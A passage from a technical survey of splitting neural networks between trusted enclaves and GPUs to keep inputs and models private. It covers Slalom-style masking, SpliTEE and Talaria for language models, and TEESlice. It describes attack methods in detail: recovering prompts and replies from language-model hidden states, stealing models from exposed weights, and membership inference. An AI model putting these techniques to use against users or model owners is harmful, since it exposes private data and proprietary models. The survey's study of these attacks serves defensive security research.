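An operator whose GPU runs the last layers can read the diagnosis without reconstructing the scan. To keep the diagnosis private, a design has to run the last layers in the TEE or keep their values masked on the GPU.

| Design | Where the last layers run | What the server sees of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ternary Model Partition | On the GPU, with only the class names in the TEE | A score for every numbered class |
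| Origami | On the GPU | The answer |
| Serdab | On the GPU or, as an option, in the TEE | The answer, unless the option is in use |
| Shredder | On the cloud server, without a TEE | The answer |
| Slalom | Linear steps on the GPU under masks, the rest in the TEE | Nothing |

Shredder deliberately allows this leak. Its threat model assumes that the user sends data to the cloud to get a label, and it tries to hide everything about the input except that label.

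Ternary Model Partition hides the class names from the operator but not the class numbers. The operator can therefore see when two patients received the same result, and how common each result is. If the model is a standard classifier with a published class list, the operator can use the list to look up the name for each number.

Running the last layers in the TEE can be slow. Narra and colleagues found that when all of VGG16 ran in an enclave, its last three layers, which have many weights, took about 40% of the running time, and half of that was spent moving data. The last layers' weights must also be kept secret, because an operator that has them and can read the values entering those layers can compute the network's output itself. Serdab's option avoids this by having the user upload the TEE's weights in encrypted form.

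### Recovering prompts from a language model

A large language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, each hidden state has 3,072 numbers. Recovering a token is much easier than rebuilding a photograph pixel by pixel, because the attacker only has to choose the right token from a fixed vocabulary of about 128,000, which takes 17 bits of information.

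In *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a prompt an operator could recover. The attack, TokenInfer, classifies each position by the token that produced it. They trained it on 80% of the texts in each of four collections and tested it on the rest: instructions for an image generator, Wikipedia articles, notes on patients and samples from a language model. From the output of the first attention layer, TokenInfer recovered 97% to 99% of the tokens in the prompts, with the highest rate, 98.6%, on the patient notes.

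These conditions favoured the attacker. The training texts came from the same collection as the targets, and Huang and colleagues chose the first attention layer because recovery gets worse in deeper layers. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) reports a second test, in which prompts were reconstructed from unmasked values with almost 80% accuracy, enough for a reader to follow most of a medical note.

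Moderate noise gave little protection. Huang and colleagues also tested Cape, which randomly alters the prompt before the model processes it, and TokenInfer still recovered about 85% of the tokens.

Language models also make it harder to treat the answer separately from the input. A classifier returns one label, but a chatbot's reply often repeats the question, including any names, symptoms or figures in it. The model also generates its reply one token at a time and feeds each token back in as input, so the reply passes through the same layers as the prompt and leaves the same kind of hidden states. TokenInfer recovered more than 97% of the reply's tokens in all four collections.

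Designers disagree about whether the reply needs protection. *Confidential Prompting* (Li, Gim and Zhong, 2024) describes Petridish, a system that hides the prompt from the company providing the model but gives that company's software access to the reply. The prompt and the values derived from it stay in a separate process for each user. A process shared by all users generates the reply and receives only a summary of how each new token relates to the prompt. Sharing that process lets the provider serve many users at once, which is much cheaper than running a copy of the model for each.

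Li, Gim and Zhong argue that the reply rarely reveals the prompt. They cite tests in which attacks that reconstruct prompts from replies did reasonably well on prompts written for research but poorly on real ones. They also argue that the summary discards too much information for anyone to work backwards from it, provided the company runs the model as agreed. A dishonest company could insert an instruction to repeat the prompt, though they say the users' processes could detect this.

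Huang and colleagues count the exposed reply as a failure. When they attacked Petridish's method, they recovered about 97.5% of the reply's tokens, the same as with no protection. The tests that Li, Gim and Zhong cite concern the wording of the prompt, but a user can lose their privacy even if that wording stays hidden. A reply that explains how to live with HIV reveals a great deal about the person who asked. For a chatbot, hiding the reply is therefore as important as hiding the prompt. Huang and colleagues' own system, Talaria, hides both by choosing each token inside a confidential virtual machine and masking whatever goes to the GPU.

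### Measurements in place of a proof

Li and colleagues find that single-point partitions lack a formal proof, and none of these designs has one. Li and colleagues add that established encryption methods are hard to apply after the cut, because the GPU's part of the network contains non-linear layers as well as linear ones.

Slalom defines input privacy as the server being unable to tell any two inputs apart. A plain split fails this definition even if the answer stays hidden, because the first layers always turn the same input into the same values. An operator who has the weights of those layers and suspects that a scan is one of two images can run both images through the layers and check which result matches the values the server received. An operator without the weights can still tell when the same scan arrives twice.

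Shredder's random noise prevents an exact match, but the operator can still check which candidate fits better. Mireshghallah and colleagues show formally that noise improves privacy by at least the uncertainty that remains about the true values after someone sees the noisy ones. This bound is again an average over all inputs, so it does not limit what the server learns from any particular input.

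The designers defend their cuts with measurements. Narra and colleagues allowed their attacker unlimited queries, and it still could not recover recognisable images from Origami's cut. Gu and colleagues gave users a tool to test their own networks before uploading them. Elgamal and Nahrstedt note that a stricter measure could replace the resolution threshold they use. Such tests can show that a cut is unsafe, but passing them shows only that it is safe against the attacks tried so far.

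Attacks have improved since then. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained on a very large collection of pictures, and steers it towards an image whose intermediate values match the observed ones. It reconstructed images closely resembling the originals from the deep layers of a large vision model, where the designs of 2018 to 2020 assumed that little of the input remained. The target was a different kind of network from VGG16, so the result does not show that Origami's particular cut leaks. But a decoder's failure in 2019 is weak evidence about what an operator could recover today.

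## Hiding the user's data with random masks

A multi-point partition can avoid these leaks by sending the GPU only linear layers, whose inputs the TEE can mask with random numbers. Slalom did this for image networks in 2018, and two 2026 systems, SpliTEE and Talaria, adapt the method to language models.

### Slalom's protocol

The masks work on whole numbers within a fixed range, so Slalom first quantises the network by multiplying every input and weight by 2⁸, or 256, and rounding. It then calculates modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. Tramèr and Boneh chose p = 2²⁴ − 3, about 16.8 million. This is larger than any value their networks produce, so true results never wrap around.

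A linear layer with weights W takes five steps:

1. Before any user data arrives, the TEE draws a random mask r, with one number from 0 to p − 1 for each input value, and computes the correction rW.
2. When the layer's input x is ready, the TEE sends x + r to the GPU.
3. The GPU returns (x + r)W.
4. The TEE subtracts rW, which leaves xW.
5. The TEE scales the result back down, applies the non-linear layer and repeats the process with a new mask for the next linear layer.

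Here is an example modulo 97, with x = (5, 7), r = (40, 90) and a matrix W whose rows are (2, 1) and (3, 4):

| Step | Calculation | Result modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|
| The TEE prepares the correction | (40×2 + 90×3, 40×1 + 90×4) = (350, 400) | (59, 12) |
| The TEE masks the input | (5 + 40, 7 + 90) = (45, 97) | (45, 0) |
| The GPU multiplies by W | (45×2 + 0×3, 45×1 + 0×4) | (90, 45) |
| The TEE subtracts the correction | (90 − 59, 45 − 12) | (31, 33) |

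Multiplying x by W directly gives the same answer, since 5×2 + 7×3 = 31 and 5×1 + 7×4 = 33.

The server receives (45, 0) and computes (90, 45). There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible inputs, and for each of them exactly one mask produces (45, 0). All masks are equally likely, so the server learns nothing about x, however much computing power it has. This one-time pad depends on the wrap-around. With ordinary addition, the second masked value would have been 97. Since no mask value exceeds 96, the server could infer that the second input value was at least 1.

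The TEE generates its masks from a short secret seed, so they only look random. Tramèr and Boneh prove privacy in two steps. First, no feasible computation can distinguish the generated masks from truly random ones. Second, with truly random masks, what the server sees has the same distribution for any input. The proof holds even if the server breaks the protocol. Slalom has a separate check for wrong results.

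The server holds W in the clear throughout, so the mask protects only the data. In the example, the server knows the rows (2, 1) and (3, 4) before the first request arrives.

The TEE must also never use a mask twice. If the next input were (6, 7) and the TEE reused r, the server would receive (46, 0). It could then subtract (45, 0) to get (1, 0), the exact difference between the two inputs. Some on-device schemes reuse masks, which makes them vulnerable.

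### What one-time pads cost

Tramèr and Boneh measured Slalom's throughput against an SGX enclave that runs the whole network:

| Network | Speed-up with masks | Speed-up with masks and the check for wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 13.0 times | 10.7 times |
| MobileNet, modified to need fewer exchanges | 5.0 times | 4.1 times |
| ResNets with 18 to 152 layers | Not reported | 4.4 to 9.0 times |

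The ResNet figures come from a preliminary version that performed all the computation but did not construct the corrections properly. Quantisation reduced accuracy only slightly, from 71.0% to 70.6% for VGG16 and from 76.9% to 76.4% for the 50-layer ResNet.

An unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as the enclave, so even the best private and verifiable result is more than four times slower than the unprotected GPU. A faster GPU would hardly help, because the GPU's work took at most 10% of Slalom's running time. The enclave spent the rest masking, unmasking and checking.

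These speeds also exclude the preparation. Computing rW takes as many multiplications as computing xW, and the TEE has to do it alone because a GPU that received r could remove the mask. Slalom therefore does the slow work earlier but does not reduce it. Tramèr and Boneh recommend private inference for data that arrive at irregular intervals and then need fast processing, because the TEE can prepare between arrivals. A server with a constant stream of requests would soon run out of corrections, and its speed would drop to roughly that of the enclave alone.

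The corrections also take up space, because the TEE can recreate r from its seed but has to store rW. VGG16's linear layers have 13.6 million outputs, so one image needs 13.6 million corrections, or about 54 MB at four bytes each. A thousand images would need 54 GB. The TEE encrypts the corrections, keeps them in ordinary memory or on a fast disk, and must read them back during inference.

Precomputation also rules out training, because the weights change after every batch of examples and a correction computed from the old weights no longer works. Tramèr and Boneh left private training as an open problem.

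### Several GPUs in place of precomputed corrections

DarKnight avoids the precomputed correction by sending different mixtures of inputs and random vectors to several GPUs. In the simplest case, with one input x and one random vector r, the TEE sends a₁x + b₁r to one GPU and a₂x + b₂r to another, and keeps the coefficients secret. Each GPU multiplies its mixture by W, and the TEE solves the two resulting equations in xW and rW for xW. It doesn't need to know rW in advance, so the method still works when the weights change. One mixture reveals nothing about x, but two GPUs that pool their mixtures lack only the coefficients needed to recover it. Adding random vectors protects against larger groups of colluding GPUs, and for a single input the scheme can be safe unless all of them collude. This guarantee is weaker than Slalom's if one cloud operator runs every GPU, because that operator can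 combine the mixtures.

Goten uses secret sharing and two TEEs, each on a machine with its own GPU. Secret sharing splits a value into random-looking parts that add up to it. In the example above, x = (5, 7) could become the shares (45, 0) and (57, 7), which add up to (5, 7) modulo 97. One GPU returns (90, 45) and the other returns (38, 85), which add up to (31, 33), as before. The second GPU does the work that Slalom's TEE does in advance. Secret sharing can also hide the weights, but the product then contains terms that combine one machine's share of x with the other's share of W, so the machines have to exchange more masked values. Goten keeps data private only if the untrusted parts of the two machines do not pool their shares. Its traffic also has to cross a network, whereas Slalom's stays inside one computer.

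### A new pad for every token

Language models need far more masks than image classifiers because they repeat the whole computation for each token of the reply. Batan Arachchige and colleagues send 169 linear steps to the GPU, six in each of Llama-3.2-3B's 28 layers and a final one that scores the vocabulary. Two of the six steps in each layer produce 8,192 numbers each, so across all layers their corrections alone come to 458,752 numbers per token, or about 1.8 MB. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a reply of 800, the TEE would need more than 1.6 GB of corrections for these two steps, and it could use them only once.

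Attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others, is also hard to mask because it multiplies two matrices, Q and K, that both depend on the user's text. If the TEE masks them as Q + R and K + S, the product contains the unwanted terms QS and RK, which the TEE cannot compute before it sees the text. SpliTEE and Talaria therefore keep this multiplication in the TEE. TwinShield, a 2025 design, sends it to the GPU along with softmax, the non-linear step that turns attention scores into proportions. Batan Arachchige and colleagues object that TwinShield disguises the non-linear part with an ad hoc mix of scaling and shuffling that has no security proof.

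Quantisation also has more visible effects in a language model, because a small rounding error can change which token the model picks, and every later token then depends on that choice. Batan Arachchige and colleagues adapted Slalom's masks to Llama-3.2-3B with 8-bit quantisation, and none of its 100 replies matched the original model's exactly. Counting exact matches overstates the harm, because a differently worded reply can be just as good. The replies scored 93% on a standard measure of similarity in meaning.

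### SpliTEE's removable noise

SpliTEE avoids quantisation by adding random noise directly to the model's floating-point numbers. The TEE is an Intel TDX virtual machine on the provider's server. Both the TEE and the untrusted GPU hold the model's weights. As in Slalom, the TEE prepares each noise vector η and its correction Wη in advance, sends x + η to the GPU and subtracts Wη from the result. Batan Arachchige and colleagues assume that the provider does the GPU's work correctly and only tries to learn the prompt from what it sees, so they do not check the GPU's results.

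The amount of noise is based on differential privacy, which limits how much an observer can learn about an input from its noisy value. The noise level depends on the sensitivity Δ, the largest distance between the values that any two tokens could produce at a given step. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation Δ/ε, so a smaller ε means more noise and more privacy.

Most of the steps sent to the GPU follow a normalisation, which limits a list of d numbers to a length of √d and then rescales each number by a learned factor. From this, Batan Arachchige and colleagues derive the bound

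Δ ≤ 2√d · (Σαᵢ⁴)^(1/4),

where the αᵢ are the learned factors. The 2 is there because two lists of length √d can point in opposite directions. They derive similar bounds for values that come out of attention and out of the activation function.

Too much noise causes rounding errors that remain after the TEE subtracts the noise. A computer that keeps seven digits stores 1.234567 + 100,000 as 100,001.2, and subtracting 100,000 then leaves only 1.2. SpliTEE keeps one large linear step of each layer in the TEE because the bound for that step requires so much noise that the rounding errors would drastically change the output.

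Batan Arachchige and colleagues compared 100 replies of 200 tokens from the protected model with those of the unprotected model. The last column below follows from their definition of privacy. It gives the highest success rate for an observer who sees one noisy value and guesses which of two equally likely tokens produced it.

| Privacy setting | Identical replies | Similarity in meaning | Best possible guess from one value |
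|---|---|---|---|
| ε ≈ 0.08 on average | 10% | 95.6% | 52% |
| ε = 0.5 | 67% | 99.4% | 60% |
| ε = 1 | 84% | 99.7% | 69% |
| ε = 5 | 98% | 99.96% | 99% |
| ε = 10 | 100% | 100% | Over 99.99% |
| Slalom's masks, adapted | 0% | 93.1% | 50% |

SpliTEE reproduces every reply exactly only at a setting where the formal guarantee is almost meaningless. With Slalom's masks, the observer can do no better than guess at random.

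The guarantee is weaker still for a whole conversation, because the operator sees many noisy values that depend on the same token. Under Batan Arachchige and colleagues' rule for combining them, k values at level ε give a total of √k × ε. Over the 169 steps of a single pass through the model, ε = 1 becomes 13, which no longer rules out a nearly certain guess. They acknowledge that a precise figure would count every step, layer and generated token, but say this would require overwhelming noise. They rely instead on the failure of their attacks.

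The attacks used a copy of Llama-3.2-3B trained to rebuild prompts from the values that reach the GPU, and were tested on 500 new prompts. Without masking, the rebuilt prompts scored about 80% for similarity in meaning to the originals. At ε = 1, the score fell to about 5%, even when the attacker had trained on noisy values. At that noise level, the rebuilt text shared fewer tokens with the true prompt than two unrelated prompts share on average. Using GPT-5.4 to repair the text raised the unmasked score to about 90% but did not improve the noisy one. The attack still failed at ε = 1,000 and succeeded at 2,500.

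These results show that SpliTEE's noise defeats this type of attack by a wide margin, but the attacker used at most three sets of values from the first layer. An operator that has the weights could instead guess a token, calculate the values it would produce at all 169 steps, and check how well they fit the noisy values. The stated guarantee doesn't cover an attack that combines evidence from every step in this way.

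Batan Arachchige and colleagues argue that fresh noise makes a stronger attack unlikely to do much better. But if a company puts the same instructions before every request, the operator can average the noisy values for those instructions over 100 requests and reduce the noise tenfold. Averaging reveals nothing about data hidden by Slalom's masks, because each masked value is uniformly random.

SpliTEE is faster than running everything in the TEE, but still slow. On average, Llama-3.2-3B took 14 times as long inside the TDX virtual machine as on the unprotected GPU, and 8.4 times as long with SpliTEE. Qwen3-4B took 36 seconds to generate 800 tokens with SpliTEE and almost 83 seconds in the virtual machine alone. The adapted version of Slalom took up to 43% longer than SpliTEE. Adding the noise made the same split only 8–9% slower, so most of the delay comes from the TEE's work and its traffic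 with the GPU. An 8.4-fold slowdown is hard to justify for an operator with confidential GPUs, which lost only 1–3% of their performance in Asad and Grunseid's tests.

### Talaria's two secrets

Talaria is designed to hide the prompt and reply from the provider, and the weights from the client. It runs the non-linear steps in a confidential virtual machine that acts for the client. Huang and colleagues called this machine "client-controlled" in an early version of the paper. In the published version, the provider creates the machine and chooses its software, and the client verifies it by attestation before sending any secrets.

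Slalom's method does not work here, because a TEE needs W to compute the correction rW, and Talaria keeps W out of the virtual machine. Huang and colleagues solve this with a mask in two parts:

1. During setup, the virtual machine sends the GPU a public matrix B with m rows and d columns, where d is the length of a hidden state and m is smaller than d. The GPU returns BW, which the virtual machine stores.
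2. For each token, the virtual machine draws a secret random list s of m numbers and uses sB as the mask. It sends x + sB to the GPU.
3. The GPU returns (x + sB)W. The virtual machine subtracts s(BW), which it can compute without W, and obtains xW.

This example uses the earlier x and W but with ordinary arithmetic, and B is the single row (1, 1). The GPU returns BW = (5, 5) during setup. If the secret number is 40, the virtual machine sends (45, 47), receives (231, 233), and subtracts 40 × (5, 5) to get (31, 33) again.

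The client's side learns from BW that each column of W adds up to 5, but many matrices have that property. In general, BW gives the client's side m equations for the d unknown weights in each column, which is too few to determine them. Huang and colleagues note that extra knowledge about the weights, for example that most of them are zero, could still narrow the possibilities to one. The GPU must also never return BW for a second, independent B, because the two sets of equations together might determine W.

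This protects the weights only if the client cannot look inside its own virtual machine. The machine handles both x and xW unmasked, and anyone who collects enough such pairs can solve for W. The provider therefore limits the machine to the software it needs, without debugging tools, and uses attestation to confirm that the client has not changed it. The same TEE must hide the prompt from the provider and the intermediate values from the client.

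Like SpliTEE, Talaria assumes a provider that follows the protocol. On four text datasets, it reduced TokenInfer's success rate from over 97% to an average of 1.3% for prompts and a similar figure for replies. The results differed little between models with 0.6 billion and 70 billion weights. An attack that searches for a matching prompt recovered less than 1% of the tokens. Huang and colleagues also report that every reply was identical to the unprotected model's. SpliTEE's rounding errors suggest that identical replies are possible only if the masks are fairly small or the arithmetic is exact.

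Talaria mainly reduces memory use. With m at half of d, its virtual machine used 8.3 GB for Qwen3-8B with a context of 256 tokens, while a full private copy of the model used 16.2 GB. With up to 32 clients at once, Talaria also answered faster than either a private copy for each client or the method behind Petridish. Huang and colleagues did not compare it with a single protected copy that serves all clients. Talaria does not reduce the protected side's arithmetic much, because when m is half of d, making the mask and its correction takes as many multiplications as the layer itself. This helps explain why the design assumes virtual machines with their own protected GPUs.

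More seriously, Talaria's mask hides only part of the input. In the example, the mask adds the same number to both values, so the server can subtract 45 from 47 and learn that the two inputs differ by exactly 2. With m rows in B, the mask varies in only m of d directions, and the server, which knows B, can recover the input exactly in the other d − m. Using d independent rows would hide the whole input, but the virtual machine could then solve for W, so no choice of m fully protects both the input and W.

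The published paper acknowledges this in an appendix and describes it as a deliberate trade-off. Huang and colleagues ran TokenInfer on the exposed part alone, and it recovered about 1% of tokens when m was half of d and only 6% when m was one hundredth of d. But in the second case 99% of the directions have no mask, so the operator has almost the entire hidden state, and TokenInfer recovers nearly every token from a complete hidden state. The attack more likely scored low because it was not retrained for the altered data than because the data lacked information.

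An operator would not need to train an attack. The inputs to the first layer's linear steps depend only on the token, because the model adds position and context later. The operator has the model's weights and knows B, so it can calculate the exposed part for every token in the vocabulary and look up each one it receives. This should recover the prompt almost completely, unless two tokens have the same exposed part.

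## What a device owner gains from the exposed part of a model

Every partition on a user's device lets the owner read some of the model's weights. Designers aim only to reduce white-box attacks to label-only black-box ones, and accept whatever the owner can learn from the labels.

Zhang and colleagues turn this aim into a test. Let A(C) be the accuracy of an attack on a partition C, and A₀ the accuracy of the same attack when the TEE holds the whole model and returns only labels. The partition is secure enough if

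|A(C) − A₀| < Δ,

where the model owner chooses the tolerance Δ. The best partition meets this condition with the least arithmetic inside the TEE.

### Five ways to choose what to shield

Zhang and colleagues sorted the published designs into five groups and tested one from each, with settings based on the original papers.

| What the TEE shields | Example | Setting in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Deep layers, near the output | DarkneTZ | The last layer |
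| Shallow layers, near the input | Serdab | The first four layers |
| Large weights | Magnitude | The 1% of weights with the largest absolute values, and the ReLU steps |
| Random intermediate layers | SOTER | 20% of the layers, with a secret multiplier on the others |
| Non-linear layers | ShadowNet | All ReLU steps, with disguised convolutions on the GPU |

*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) was designed to prevent membership inference on phones and other small devices. It drew on earlier findings that a network's first layers learn general features, such as colours, while the last layers learn features specific to the task, such as the identity of a face. The last layers therefore reveal the most about the training data.

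A white-box attacker can use gradients to infer whether a record was in the training data. Gradients measure how much each weight would have to change for the model to fit a given record better. Yang, Ramshankar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Securing Deep Neural Networks on Edge from Membership Inference Attacks* that a well-trained model already fits its training data, so records from that data usually produce small gradients. The attacker trains a classifier to distinguish training records from other records by their gradients.

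Mo and colleagues built DarkneTZ with TrustZone on a development board similar to a phone. With only the output layer in the TEE, the attack did no better than random guessing, and the protection added 3% overhead. Filling all the available secure memory with layers raised the overhead to at most 10%. But according to Yang and colleagues, the TEE's operating system allows a program about 16 MB of secure memory, so DarkneTZ could fit only the last layer of VGG-7, a small image network.

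Zhang and colleagues left five designs out of the test. Slalom, DarKnight and GINN do not hide the model from the device's owner, Goten needs two TEEs that verify each other, and eNNclave made the models much less accurate.

### An attacker with a public model

Companies often build a classifier by downloading a public model and training it further on their own data. A device owner can download the same public model, but the DarkneTZ and Magnitude papers tested attackers who did not use one.

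A device owner can realistically find the right public model. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI in phones, describes an earlier attack that identified the public models behind Android apps and used them to craft misleading inputs, which worked on 38 of 53 apps. That attack did not steal the models, but it also depended on first identifying the right public model.

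Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker a public model and a budget of queries smaller than 1% of the victim's training set. The attack has three phases:

1. Initialisation. The attacker works out the victim's architecture and downloads a public model with the same or an equivalent one. The attacker then overwrites its weights with whatever the partition exposes. For ShadowNet, the attacker first uses the public model to undo the disguise.
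2. Model stealing. The attacker submits images to the protected model, collects the labels and trains the copy on them.
3. Membership inference. The protected model returns only labels, but the attacker can read the copy's confidence scores. A second classifier uses those scores to judge whether an image was in the victim's training data.

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues trained three image networks (AlexNet, ResNet18 and a version of VGG16) on each of four datasets, giving 12 combinations. CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, STL10 has larger photographs in 10 classes, and UTKFace consists of faces.

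Each design was compared with two extremes. With no shield, the attacker can copy the whole model without any queries. With the whole model shielded as a black box, the attacker starts from the public model and gets labels from the victim model, but sees none of the victim model's weights.

### How much the attacker recovered

The first two columns of figures below show the results for ResNet18 on CIFAR10. The last two give the published averages over all 12 combinations, as multiples of the black-box result.

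| Protection | Accuracy of the copy | Accuracy of membership inference | Average for stealing | Average for membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 95.91% | 70.37% | 4.28 | 1.39 |
| DarkneTZ | 87.55% | 65.01% | 3.92 | 1.28 |
| Serdab | 93.94% | 66.59% | 4.03 | 1.34 |
| Magnitude | 89.92% | 59.12% | 3.91 | 1.25 |
| SOTER | 92.61% | 52.67% | 3.76 | 1.16 |
| ShadowNet | 91.58% | 69.53% | 4.28 | 1.39 |
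| Black box | 19.88% | 50.00% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All five designs failed by a wide margin. For ResNet18 on CIFAR10, a black-box attacker with a few hundred labels got a copy that was about 20% accurate. The exposed weights raised that to about 90%, close to the original model's accuracy.

The multiples depend on how well the black-box attacker does. On UTKFace that attacker already reaches 45–49%, so even taking the whole model gives only about twice the black-box level. The published average for ShadowNet looks too high. Its 12 individual results average 3.98, which is below the unshielded level but higher than the averages for DarkneTZ, Magnitude and SOTER.

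Some combinations of model and dataset were harder to attack. For AlexNet on STL10, SOTER and ShadowNet held the copy's accuracy to 38% and 36%, compared with 77% with no shield and 15% with black-box access. A model owner could not rely on this protection, because both designs did badly on most other combinations. Li and colleagues later extended the experiments and found the same pattern. Stealing was 3.85 to 4.56 times the black-box level with a shield and 4.57 times with none.

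Random guessing is right 50% of the time in membership inference, so multiples of 1.16 to 1.39 mean that the attacker was right about 58–70% of the time. The black-box result of exactly 50% applies only to this attack, in which the copy is trained on so few labels that it contains almost no trace of the victim's training data. Other label-only attacks can do better, reaching 66% in the tests that Schlögl and Böhme cite.

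DarkneTZ found that hiding the output layer reduces the attack to guessing, but its attacker had to work without that layer. The later attacker rebuilt the layer from labels and then studied the complete copy, which is why the result for DarkneTZ here seems to contradict the earlier finding.

Serdab fails for another reason. Elgamal and Nahrstedt designed it to hide inputs from a cloud provider, and shielding the early layers, as it does, makes sense for that purpose. But those layers learn the most general features, which a device owner can get from a public model, so shielding them keeps little from the owner.

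### Why shielding a few layers is not enough

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to when the model owner chooses which parts to hide. The owner starts with a public model, trains it on private data and only then makes that choice. By then, the private data has changed the weights throughout the network.

For a layer that comes from the public model, the trained weights can be written as

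W = P + D,

where P is the public version and D is the change from private training. The attacker reads W directly in every exposed layer. In a hidden layer the attacker can start from P, so only D is missing, and a few hundred labels can partly make up for it.

The last layer usually has no public version, because the private task has its own classes. But it can be very small. In a ResNet18 with ten classes, it has 512 × 10 = 5,120 weights, out of about 11 million in total. If the TEE shields only this layer, the attacker has all the features the victim learned and only needs to find out how they map to the ten labels.

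An obvious remedy is to shield more of the model. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of a network's arithmetic must run inside the TEE under each strategy to reach the black-box level. They left out ShadowNet because it has no setting for how much to shield.

| What the TEE shields | Needed against stealing, on average | Needed against membership inference, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Deep layers | 82% | 17% |
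| Shallow layers | 95% | 68% |
| Large weights | 91% | 56% |
| Random intermediate layers | 95% | 42% |

To prevent stealing, these strategies have to shield nearly the whole network, which defeats the purpose of a partition. The share that must be shielded also varies widely around the averages. For AlexNet, the strategy of shielding deep layers had to cover 39% of the arithmetic on STL10 but 100% on CIFAR10. A model owner could find the right setting only by attacking each new model in advance.

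The membership inference results partly support DarkneTZ, which was designed with that attack in mind. Shielding the deep layers protected against it with by far the least computation, although shielding only one layer was usually not enough. On ResNet18, reducing the attack to the black-box level required shielding 24% of the arithmetic for every dataset.

### TEESlice: private training only inside the TEE

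TEESlice reverses the order by dividing the network before private training begins. A public model, called the backbone, keeps its original weights. All private training goes into small additional pieces called slices, which run in the TEE. Zhang and colleagues build the model as follows:

1. They connect slices to the backbone. Each slice takes the output of one backbone layer and feeds a nearby later one, and is about 18 times smaller than the layer it feeds.
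2. They train the slices on the private data. Each slice also has an importance factor α that multiplies its output, and training adjusts this factor together with the slice's weights.
3. They remove every slice with α below 0.05. They then repeatedly remove the least important ones and retrain, continuing only while accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's.
4. They place the remaining slices and the backbone's non-linear steps in the TEE, and the backbone's linear layers on the GPU.

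The values sent to the GPU still need protection because they include the slices' results, and an owner who could read a slice's inputs and outputs could solve for its weights. TEESlice masks these values with one-time pads, as Slalom does, but Slalom uses the pads to hide the user's data from a server, while TEESlice uses them to hide the model from the user. The GPU still sees the weights it multiplies by, which is harmless because the backbone is public.

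The same attack produced copies of TEESlice models that were, on average, 1.23 times as accurate as copies made with only black-box access. Membership inference was no better than guessing in all 12 combinations. For ResNet18 on CIFAR10, the copy was 31% accurate, compared with 20% for the black-box copy and at least 88% for copies of models protected by the five earlier designs.

Model stealing against TEESlice was about as successful as against a black box. The attacker did better than against a black box in eight combinations of model and dataset and worse in four. The largest gap was for VGG16 on CIFAR10, where the copy reached 31% accuracy against TEESlice and 15% against a black box. Some of this gap may come from the copy's architecture, since accuracy fell to 21% when the attacker used VGG16's own architecture instead of TEESlice's.

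Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of queries from 50 to 30,000 and found no statistically significant difference between TEESlice and a black box. This suggests that the exposed backbone gives the owner little help, even with many queries. An owner who can make 30,000 queries might still attack TEESlice successfully, because even a black box might not stop them.

On average the TEE did 4.95% of the arithmetic, with a range from 0.3% for VGG16 to 12.5% for AlexNet. Zhang and colleagues measured speed, in images per second, on a desktop computer with Intel SGX and an NVIDIA GTX 1080 graphics card:

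| | AlexNet | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model in the TEE | 6.6 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| TEESlice | 41–86 | 47–65 | 42–73 |
| Unprotected GPU | 495 | 289 | 103 |

TEESlice ran 18 times as fast as the TEE alone on average, and always processed more than the 30 images a second that Zhang and colleagues take as the minimum for real-time use. But every TEESlice model tested had a ResNet18 backbone, whichever network it replaced, so the speed-ups of 27 to 47 times for VGG16 partly come from switching to a smaller network. For ResNet18 itself, the speed-up was six to nine times. The GPU took only 3% of the running time, and the slices, the non-linear steps and moving data took the rest.

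As with Slalom, these speeds exclude the time spent preparing the corrections for the masks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that either the TEE or the model provider can prepare them in advance. If the TEE does it, it still performs most of the arithmetic that TEESlice saves, but at a different time. If the provider does it, the device needs more corrections whenever it runs out, which is awkward for a model meant to work offline.

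Zhang and colleagues report no loss of accuracy, which is roughly true on average. However, ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR100 fell from 79.9% to 76.8%, more than the 1% that the pruning step should allow. Their statistical test found no significant difference, but it compared only eight pairs of models, too few to detect small losses reliably.

### When no suitable public backbone exists

TEESlice needs a public model that already computes much of what the task requires. eNNclave also combines public layers with a private part in the TEE, but it puts the private part only at the end. When Zhang and colleagues put each model's last layer in the TEE and used public layers for the rest, accuracy fell by 34% on average. TEESlice avoids most of this loss because its slices can correct the public model's intermediate values at many points.

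All the image tests used everyday photographs and faces, for which good public models are easy to find. A task very different from anything in public datasets, such as reading a new kind of industrial sensor, would probably need more or larger slices. More computation would then run in the TEE, and the speed advantage would shrink.

*TransLinkGuard* (2024), which presents a rival design for language models, argues that schemes that protect only added private parameters neglect others that matter just as much to what the model can do. This objection has little force if the backbone is public, because a thief gains nothing by copying weights that anyone can download. But it is decisive for a company that trained its own base model from scratch, because the backbone would contain the company's most valuable weights and TEESlice would expose them to every customer.

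For companies that adapt a public language model, TEESlice fits well with LoRA, a common training method. LoRA leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B, so the layer computes xW + xAB. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, A has 8 columns and B has 8 rows, then A and B together have 65,536 weights, 1/256 as many as W. Li and colleagues extended TEESlice to LoRA and report the same protection as a TEE that holds the whole model.

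### TensorShield: choosing what to hide by simulated attack

TensorShield returns to the older order, in which the owner trains the whole model first and then chooses what to hide. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, argue that earlier designs failed because they hid the wrong parts. They choose individual tensors, meaning blocks of weights within a layer, and score each tensor k by

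Iₖ = (1/n) Σ (∂L/∂wᵢ · Δwᵢ) × (1 − cos(f_private, f_public)).

The first factor estimates how much the tensor's n weights contributed to reducing the training error L. The second compares which image areas matter to the private and public models at that point in the network. If the areas are the same, the factor is close to zero, because an attacker could get the same ability from the public model. A tensor therefore scores highly only if it is important and private training has changed its role.

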